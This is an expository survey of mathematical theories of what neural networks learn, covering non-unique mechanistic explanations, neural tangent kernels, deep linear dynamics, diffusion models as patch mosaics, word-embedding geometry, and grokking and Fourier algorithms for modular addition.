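Ordinary networks have real weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. For deep networks, it covers only a first layer with complex weights, under extra conditions. Nobody knows whether it extends to attention, which language models use to combine information from different tokens. The theorem also doesn't determine k, and Levine points out that researchers still discover which representations a network uses only after training it. Still, a theory of learned functions needs results like this, which derive specific predictions about the weights from a property of the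 function.

### Several explanations for one network

Even if we recovered the weights, we would still have to describe what they do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has several natural algorithms, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

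Researchers commonly look for an explanation in one of two ways. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers with everything else deleted, and then assign a logical meaning to each of its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, and an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of each. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, the experimenter replaces those neurons' activations with those from a different input and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

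As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

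These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit stays valid when a harmless connection is added, so many of the 85 may overlap heavily. XOR also has only four distinct inputs (apart from the noise added in training), so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But the matches with two different algorithms can't be dismissed this way, because those explanations differ on what the network computes along the way.

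Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. A pragmatist would say that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it, so having several explanations is not a problem. Wu and colleagues defended their method on these grounds when Makelov and colleagues argued that such methods could misrepresent the mechanism. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Researchers who want a unique explanation could choose the smallest circuit, but in these experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one. A more promising proposal is to require an explanation to account for every internal state of the network, including states in the parts it leaves out, though it isn't clear that even this would always leave just one explanation.

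### Which object should a theory describe?

Someone rebuilding a network whose weights will never change needs to know only its function and can ignore arguments about which of the 45,543 interpretations is correct.

Knowing a network's function isn't enough to predict how further training will change it. A single neuron a·ReLU(wx) computes ReLU(x) both when w = 1 and a = 1 and when w = ½ and a = 2. After one training step on the example x = 1, y = 2, with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the first version becomes 1.44·ReLU(x) and the second becomes 1.89·ReLU(x). Rescaling the weights this way preserves the function but changes what the network learns next, while reordering neurons doesn't affect the function or later learning.

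A theory of mechanisms therefore has to state its symmetries, and the right list depends on what people intend to do with the network. If the goal is to predict the effect of deleting or replacing neurons, the theory can treat two explanations as descriptions of the same mechanism exactly when they give the same predictions for all such changes. If they disagree about any change, an experiment can decide between them.

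## Which learned functions can be predicted from the training data alone?

Identifying weights or circuits requires a trained network. In a few cases, theorists can calculate what a network will compute, or at least how it will represent its inputs, without training it. They need to know the architecture and the training procedure as well as the data, because the data alone don't determine the function, and so far they have had to simplify at least one of the three.

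### Very wide networks

The easiest network to predict is one whose weights hardly move during training. If θ stays close to its starting value θ₀, a straight-line approximation works well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for x would change per unit change in each weight. This is linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of x.

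Suppose we train on several inputs with tiny steps of gradient descent, using half the summed squared error as the loss. A step that corrects the error on a training input x₁ moves the weights along ∇f(x₁; θ₀). This also changes the output for every other input x, in proportion to

K(x, x₁) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x₁; θ₀).

K is the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs, and under this one, two inputs are similar if training on one of them changes the output for the other. Write X for all the training inputs together, y for their desired outputs, and r for the errors that remain, y − f(X). During training,

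rate of change of f(x) = K(x, X) r,

rate of change of r = −K(X, X) r.

The second equation makes the errors decay exponentially. If the network's output is zero at the start, r begins at y, and adding up the first equation over the whole of training gives

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y.

Statisticians know this formula as kernel regression. We can calculate everything on the right-hand side before training begins.

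Take two training points with y = (1, 0) and K(X, X) = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], so each point has similarity 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. Then K(X, X)⁻¹ y = (4/3, −2/3). A new point with kernel values 0.8 and 0.6 gets

f(x) = 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.6 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

A similarity-weighted average of the two targets would give 0.57. The formula gives a higher value because it accounts for the overlap between the two training points.

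The same equations describe the network at every moment of training. In this example, the average of the two errors shrinks three times as fast as the difference between them. The network therefore first raises both outputs, and its output for the second training point climbs to about 0.19 before returning to the target of 0. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that, in general, training is fastest along the directions in which the kernel is largest, which gives engineers a possible reason to stop training early.

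All this depends on the weights barely changing during training, which happens in very wide networks. Consider a network with n hidden units whose output is their sum divided by √n. At the start, the units' contributions are random and mostly cancel, so dividing by √n keeps the output moderate. Training can shift all the contributions in the same direction, so that the changes add up. If each contribution changes by δ, the output changes by nδ/√n, or √n·δ. With 10,000 units, changing each contribution by only 0.01 moves the output by 1. As n grows, the change in each unit shrinks towards zero, and so does the change in K. *Neural Tangent Kernel* proved that K is constant during training in the infinite-width limit. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) then proved that a wide enough ReLU network, once fully trained, makes the same prediction as kernel regression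 on any given input.

### Lazy and rich training

Researchers call this kind of training lazy. The function it produces can be calculated, but the hidden features stay as they were at random initialisation. Suppose the right answer depends on only one of 100 input numbers. In an ordinary fully connected network, the kernel gives all 100 the same importance, and training doesn't change that. A network that learns features would come to rely on the one that matters. Simon and colleagues therefore warn that calculations based on lazy networks often overestimate how much data real networks need.

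If we divide the output by n instead of √n, changing each of the n units by δ changes the output by nδ/n = δ. Each unit therefore has to change substantially for the output to do so, however many units there are. Training in which the features change like this is called rich, and the μP recipe for setting learning rates extends the idea to deep networks.

The choice also matters in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a "student" network with 200 hidden units learns to match a "teacher" network with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its hidden units grew in magnitude during training and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the units barely moved, although the loss still fell. Someone could have used the first student's weights to work out how the teacher was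 built, but would have learned very little from the second student's.

Networks in practical use learn features, though Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to lazy. Theorists have no equally general formula for rich training. They have solved particular nonlinear models, such as networks whose inputs are random Gaussian numbers and whose targets depend on only a few directions in the input. Some have also modified kernel methods so that the features adapt to the task. Theorists haven't yet combined these solutions into a single framework.

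### Networks without nonlinearities

An older approach studies networks that learn features but have no activation functions. The network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, and with enough hidden units it ends up at the ordinary least-squares fit, so its final function is easy to predict. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows what such a network has learned at each moment during training.

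They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, so that everything relevant in the dataset is contained in the correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits these correlations into separate directions. Each direction links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and has a strength s. Let a be how strongly the first layer transmits one of these patterns, and b how strongly the second layer does. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

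τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a time unit set by the learning rate. If the weights start small, a and b are roughly equal, and the product u = ab obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor u makes growth slow at first, and the factor s − u stops it once u reaches s. Starting from a small value u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

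The learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network picks up the strongest direction first.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied this to a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Adding "grows", which all four share, and "has roots", which the plants share, makes the arithmetic neat. With u₀ = 0.001, the four directions are:

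| Direction | Strength s | Time until half learned |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.2τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.5τ |

At time 2.5τ the network mostly distinguishes animals from plants but hardly distinguishes the canary from the salmon. Its output is then 0.51 for "the canary can fly" and 0.38 for "the canary can swim", though the second output started near 0 and will return there. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's temporary false beliefs, and the order of learning to children's tendency to learn broad categories before narrow ones. These stages are an effect of depth, because a network with one layer of weights would learn all four directions at the same relative rate.

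The theory also predicts that a network with fewer hidden units than there are directions will learn only the strongest directions. With two hidden units, the network in this example would never learn to tell the canary from the salmon.

Saxe and colleagues found that their curves also fitted a network with tanh units reasonably well on a similar hierarchical task. They cautioned that this fit probably depended on the task, and that the solutions should become inaccurate once the nonlinearity matters. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the method to ReLU networks by analysing them as collections of linear modules. But a purely linear network can't compute even |x|, so these results are better evidence about the order in which networks learn than about the functions that practical networks compute.

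### Image generators as patch mosaics

The most impressive predictions for nonlinear networks concern diffusion models, which generate images. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to images. To create an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

The best possible solution to this training task turns out to be useless. Suppose that at some stage the process has multiplied the original image by c and added noise of variance v. Given a noisy image x, the ideal denoiser pulls x towards every training image z at once:

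pull on x = (1/v) Σ W(z) · (cz − x),

with W(z) proportional to exp(−|x − cz|² / 2v).

W(z) is the probability that x is a noisy version of the training image z, and the weights W add up to 1. As x gets closer to one training image, that image's weight rises and x moves more strongly toward it, until the two match exactly. A model that denoised perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models usually produce new images, so they must denoise imperfectly in some useful way.

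Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attributed the failure to two constraints on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The first is locality, which means that the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of nearby pixels. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that satisfies both:

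pull on pixel p = (1/v) Σ W(q) · (cq₀ − x_p),

with W(q) proportional to exp(−|x_patch − cq|² / 2v).

Here x_p is the current value of the pixel and x_patch is the patch around it. The sum runs over every patch q of that size in every training image, and q₀ is the central pixel of q. The formula is almost the same as before, but each pixel now has its own set of weights. Distant parts of the picture can therefore move towards different training images, which produces a mosaic of training patches. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch that most resembles the patch around it.

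Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the local version can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide qualify, because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre. A lone black pixel on white doesn't, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. The number of pictures that qualify grows exponentially with the size of the image.

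To test the theory, they gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They used two convolutional designs, ResNet and UNet. The table gives the median r² over 100 images (1 is a perfect match) for the theory and for the ideal denoiser, which only memorises.

| Training images | ResNet: theory | ResNet: memorising | UNet: theory | UNet: memorising |
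|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The results for CIFAR10 are the most convincing because memorising explains so little there, whereas on FashionMNIST, memorised images of clothes already match the UNet's output fairly well. The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in image generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture develops into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. Since the formula contains no trained weights, it also suggests why different diffusion networks can turn the same noise into nearly the same image.

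These predictions use some information from the trained network as well as the training data. The patch size shrinks as the noise disappears, and Kamb and Ganguli have no way to predict it, so they had to measure it in the trained network at each stage. They also had to train the network to find out which version of their formula matched it best. In most cases the best version compares patches near an edge only with training patches from a matching edge. For the UNet trained on faces, a version without equivariance did better (0.90 against 0.85), apparently because the network had learned where in the picture eyes and mouths belong.

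The theory does worse when the network has attention layers, which violate locality by letting distant parts of an image affect each other directly. On CIFAR10, the median r² for a UNet with attention was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for memorising. In many cases the network seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object and smooth the background. The theory doesn't describe this step, which is a large part of what people want from an image generator. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) takes up Kamb and Ganguli's mechanism and examines whether there is a universal theory of how diffusion models produce new images.

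### Words and their neighbours

For language, theorists can predict some representations from counts of how often words appear near each other. The algorithm word2vec assigns each word a vector, called an embedding, and adjusts the vectors so that words that often occur together have a large inner product. The embeddings can complete analogies without being trained to do so. For example, king − man + woman is close to queen.

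Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation that they could solve. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. Under a suitable weighting of word pairs, training makes the inner products of the embeddings match the matrix

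M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

as closely as the number of dimensions allows. An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, 2/3 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do. The embeddings can't match M exactly, because there are far fewer dimensions than words. They capture its strongest independent patterns (its top eigenvectors), one after another, along the same S-shaped curves as in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks.

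Anyone can therefore count word pairs, compute M and extract the patterns without training anything. This takes about ten minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Karkada and colleagues compared embeddings computed this way with trained ones, using 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia and 200 dimensions. The embeddings computed from M completed 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 65.1% for embeddings trained on the simplified loss and 68.0% for word2vec.

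An older theory did much worse. In place of M_ij, it used the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), which would be the right target if the embeddings had unlimited dimensions. Embeddings computed from that matrix completed only 8.4% of the analogies. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so rare pairs dominate the calculation. M avoids this problem because it never goes below −2.

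Similar analogy scores don't prove that two sets of embeddings match, because each set could complete different analogies. Karkada and colleagues also compared the main directions in the embeddings from word2vec and the simplified model, and found them similar. In both, the top three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. Later directions became hard to interpret.

### Why months form a circle

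When researchers plot a language model's internal representations of the twelve months, they find a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle from M. They observed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so April and May are related in much the same way as October and November. Moving every month forward by one leaves this part of M unchanged. As with the shift-invariant neuron in Marchetti and colleagues' theorem, the symmetry forces the solutions to be waves. Each month's embedding then consists of pairs of coordinates

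cos(2πnm/12) and sin(2πnm/12),

where m is the number of the month and n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a separate amplitude for each n. The pair with n = 1 traces a circle over the year. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between months. If it fell by a factor of e over half a year, the second wave would have about half the amplitude of the first and the third about a third, so they would add ripples to the circle.

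The same kind of calculation predicts an open, rippled curve for years, because they don't wrap around like months. For places on a map, it predicts patterns that vary slowly across the country. Karkada and colleagues found all of these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models. The theory also explains why a weighted sum of activations can recover a year or a latitude, since a few slow waves are enough to approximate a straight line.

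In one experiment, they deleted from M all the information about which months occur together. The months' embeddings still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August, so the order of the months can still be recovered from how they co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary. In their model, the seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while the deletion affects only 12 × 12 entries.

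The proofs apply to word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector, but a large language model changes its representation of a word according to context. The theory doesn't explain why the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when a prompt makes it clear that "May" is a month rather than a verb. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gets a little closer to language models by analysing a simplified version of their training task, and also finds that concepts emerge as the main directions in the statistics of the data. However, its exact solutions require a squared loss, and language models normally use a different one. The circle of months is also only a representation, so predicting it isn't enough to predict how a model will answer a question about dates.

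### What each prediction assumes

| Case | Architecture and training | Data | What theorists can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy networks | Extreme width, features that stay fixed | Any | The output for any input |
| Deep linear networks | No nonlinearity, small initial weights | Uncorrelated, equally variable inputs | The function at every stage of training |
| Diffusion models | Convolutions without attention | Any images, though tests used small ones | The image made from given noise, using patch sizes measured in a trained network |
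| Word embeddings | One vector per word, simplified loss, small initial weights | Any text | The vectors, up to rotation |
| Months and years | As for word embeddings | Co-occurrence that depends only on distance in time | The shape that the vectors form |

The restrictions on architecture are the most limiting. None of the exact results covers large language models, because these models have nonlinearities, attention and features that change during training.

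The theories also differ in how much they explain. The formulas for lazy networks and diffusion models predict outputs very well, but every prediction uses the entire training set. With a million training examples, K(X, X) has a trillion entries. Someone could use these formulas to calculate the learned function without training a network, but they would learn little about what in the data matters. The linear theories apply to much simpler models, but they reduce the data to a ranked list of directions, some of which people can name, such as animals versus plants or the time of year.

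## What does the best understood example, modular addition, show?

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, the sum 3 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again at 0 after 6. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For this task, researchers have the learned function, a detailed account of the mechanism, and weights that solve the problem without training. They can also check agreement on every input, since there are only p² of them.

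Each network receives the p numbers as separate symbols, with no indication that they are numbers. It has to learn how the symbols relate from the part of the table in its training data. It gives every possible answer a score and outputs the one with the highest score.

### Grokking

Networks trained on such tables can start to generalise long after they have fitted the training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on half the table for division mod 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it showed little sign of generalising until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

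The delay before the network generalises depends heavily on the amount of data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. On some tables the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y mod 97, it only memorised the training entries, even with 95% of the table.

Grokking also occurs on tasks other than arithmetic and in models other than neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression.

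### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that one of these networks uses. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons on 30% of the table for p = 113, and it grokked after around 10,000 passes through the data. Its algorithm represents each number as an angle.

Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and represents b in the same way. It then combines them using the school identities

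cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

This adds the angles, and going past a full turn automatically takes care of the "mod p". Finally, the score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

summed over a few frequencies. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, the network can store them as weights, and this last step is an ordinary weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum when c equals a + b mod p, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

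Here are the scores for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 together | k = 1, 2 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its neighbours come close. A second frequency lowers their scores, and with all three, every wrong answer gets the same low score. For p = 113, the neighbours come much closer, and with k = 1 alone the right answer would beat them by only 0.0015. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 away from it, would score 2.59.

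The evidence for this account is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a sum of five cosines, fitting one coefficient for each. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores and lowered the test loss from the network's 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its performance clearly worse, while deleting everything except those five improved it.

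The account is less complete for individual neurons. A single frequency explained at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but less in the other 79.

### What changes before the jump

Because they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track the mechanism as it formed. At each stage of training, they removed these frequencies from the scores and measured how much the training loss rose. During the first 1,400 passes it didn't rise, so the network was relying on memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the frequencies raised the loss more and more, so the Fourier mechanism was growing even though the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.

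The test loss dropped only after that, between passes 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute the drop to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The Fourier mechanism needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised part, which had been spoiling the answers on new inputs. This explains the drop in hindsight, but they couldn't predict when it would come, and their measurement requires knowing the frequencies the network ends up using.

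Weight decay probably isn't the whole explanation of grokking. These transformers didn't grok without it or some similar restraint. But the division example that took a million steps used no weight decay, and *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports grokking in a simpler network trained by plain gradient descent with no such restraint.

### Weights without training

Gromov also wrote down a formula for weights that solve the task. The network has one hidden layer, whose activation function squares its input. Each hidden neuron has a frequency k and three phases. Its incoming weights are cos(A) for the first number and cos(B) for the second, and its outgoing weight for answer c is cos(C), where

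A = 2πka/p + φ₁, B = 2πkb/p + φ₂, C = 2πkc/p + φ₃.

The neuron adds its two incoming values and squares the result:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

So squaring produces the products used in the trigonometric identities. The outgoing weight then multiplies everything by cos C, which turns cos(A + B) into ½cos(A + B − C) + ½cos(A + B + C). If the phases are chosen at random, except that φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, they drop out of A + B − C, leaving cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the same score as before. Every other term keeps a random phase. With many neurons those terms nearly cancel, while the useful ones add up, so accuracy rises with width.

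The formula is informative because trained networks have similar weights, not just because it gives the right answers, which one line of code can also do. Gromov found that the trained networks' neurons were also periodic, with phases that nearly satisfied φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. These networks needed less width than the formula to reach perfect accuracy, since training can find phases that cancel better than the formula's random ones.

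The construction extends to other operations. Replacing a and b with their squares in the incoming weights gives a network that computes a² + b². *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives analytic weights for sums of several numbers, and a trained network that added four numbers mod 11 had qualitatively similar weights. Gromov had no formula for multiplication in 2023, but an observation by Power and colleagues leads to one for nonzero numbers. Every nonzero number mod a prime p is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents mod p − 1. Mod 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Relabelling the nonzero numbers by their exponents therefore turns Gromov's network for addition into one for multiplication.

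### Why training finds waves

Weights other than Gromov's also work. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that fits the entire table without confining its neurons to a few frequencies. The paper uses the margin to explain why training doesn't produce such solutions. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, taken at the input where this gap is smallest. Scaling up the weights of any network of this type can enlarge its margin, so a fair comparison requires networks whose weights have the same overall size. With a very small penalty on weight size, the weights that minimise the loss have nearly the largest margin possible for their size.

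Morwani and colleagues proved that for networks with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, every solution with the largest margin has a single frequency in each neuron, with phases that satisfy Gromov's condition. This is because a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three strengths, one for each set of weights. Splitting a neuron's weights evenly between two frequencies divides each strength by √2, so each product is only 0.35 of the single-frequency value, and the two add up to 0.71 of it. A neuron therefore contributes more to the margin when all its weights use the same frequency.

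They also proved that the network as a whole must use every frequency. The table for p = 7 suggests why, since no wrong answer stands out when all three frequencies are used.

This doesn't match the transformer, which used five of the 56 frequencies. The theorem assumes training on the whole table and an unusual penalty, based on the cube of the size of each neuron's weights. The transformer had attention, ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay. Even in one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty, Morwani and colleagues found neurons with only about 90% of their power in one frequency. I think the theorem convincingly explains single-frequency neurons, but it doesn't predict how many frequencies a practical network will use. Levine asks whether singular learning theory could also explain the waves, starting with the case of p = 5 and nine hidden neurons.

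### How a neuron gets its frequency

A margin theorem describes where training should end up, not how it gets there. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed each neuron from its random starting weights, which contain a mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, let α and β be its strength in the incoming and outgoing weights, and let D be the mismatch between their phases (twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing one). With squared activations and small starting weights, early training approximately follows

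dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

while D itself moves towards zero. The frequencies don't affect each other at this stage. But each one grows faster the stronger it already is and the better its phases match, so a small early lead becomes overwhelming. If all the frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest mismatch wins with high probability. In that setting, someone could read off a neuron's eventual frequency before training started.

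In their experiments with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, the trained networks used all 11 frequencies. Each neuron applies the same weights to both inputs, so φ₁ = φ₂ and some terms that cancel in Gromov's network remain. In the idealised version with squared activations, the right answer scores 10.5, up to a common factor, while 2a and 2b each score 4.75 and everything else scores −1. The network still gives the right answer, but a description that left out the smaller peaks at 2a and 2b would get the scores wrong.

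To test this account, He and colleagues took a network trained with ReLU and swapped in other activation functions without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing. This fits the theory, because ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|), and the contributions from x cancel across neurons, leaving |x| to do what squaring does in Gromov's formula.

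### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, complicated the story by arguing that similar transformers often use a different algorithm. They call the angle-adding method the clock. In their alternative, the pizza, the network adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of adding their angles:

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

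This vector points at half the required angle or in the opposite direction, and doubling its angle gives the right result in both cases. Its length depends on a − b. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the length is 0.45 when k = 1 and 1.80 when k = 2, out of a maximum of 2. A pizza network therefore gets a weak signal from some frequencies on some inputs and depends more on the other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues reported abrupt switches between the two algorithms as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

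In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed that there were two algorithms in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They grouped the neurons in the first hidden layer by frequency and studied the shape formed by each group's values before the activation function. If each neuron shifts a and b by the same phase, the shape is a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions here.

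Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in both a published clock network and a published pizza network. Among hundreds of newly trained networks, those with trainable attention, which supposedly learn clocks, were also almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. The torus appeared only in networks that received a and b side by side, without adding their representations first.

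This is strong evidence against a clock in the first hidden layer of these networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also draw the broader conclusion that all the networks use the same kind of mechanism, but this depends on how they define "the same kind". A disc is a flattened torus, and they treat a shape and its flattened version as the same family. Flattening loses information, though, and makes the strength of the signal depend on a − b, so predicting the activations requires knowing which version a network has.

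At a more abstract level, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as carrying out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few frequencies together leave only one. This account describes the strategy well but gives less detail about what individual neurons do.

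### When the order matters

Modular addition gives the same result in either order. Permutations don't: swapping the first two cards in a row and then the last two isn't the same as doing it the other way round. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Fourier account to such groups. They proposed that a network assigns matrices R(a) and R(b) to its two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores a candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

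R(a)R(b)R(c⁻¹).

The trace is largest when c is the correct product, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and this score is twice the cosine from before. Morwani and colleagues proved a matching margin theorem for some of these groups, including permutations of up to five objects. In a maximum-margin network, each neuron's weights come from a single irreducible representation. Irreducible representations also appear in the theorem by Marchetti and colleagues.

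Stander and colleagues (2024) explained permutation networks differently, using cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, and following each of its members with the same extra permutation gives a coset. Power and colleagues had already seen signs of cosets in a network trained on permutations of five objects. Its output weights formed clusters, each a coset of a ten-element subgroup. Knowing which coset contains the answer narrows the choice from 120 permutations to ten, and cosets of other subgroups could narrow it further.

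Looking for representations in the weights can't settle this dispute, because any function on a finite group is a combination of entries of representation matrices. This includes a function that only records which coset a permutation belongs to, so a neuron could have the weights that Chughtai and colleagues expect and still be part of a coset algorithm. Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to unify the two accounts, and checked the result with a method that scores explanations by what they can be used to prove about the network.

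### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the basic procedure of the method, which is called compact proofs. A researcher turns an explanation of a network into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower limit on the network's accuracy. An explanation is better if its limit is closer to the true accuracy and its program needs less computation. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network works, so a good explanation's program has to need less computation than that.

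Modular addition shows how understanding a network could reduce the work of checking it. Checking the whole table for p = 113 means running the network 12,769 times. The five-cosine score depends only on a + b − c, so 113 values cover every case. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and every wrong answer scores at most 2.59, a margin of at least 2.41. A proof that the network's real scores, suitably scaled, always stay within 1.2 of the formula would therefore prove 100% accuracy.

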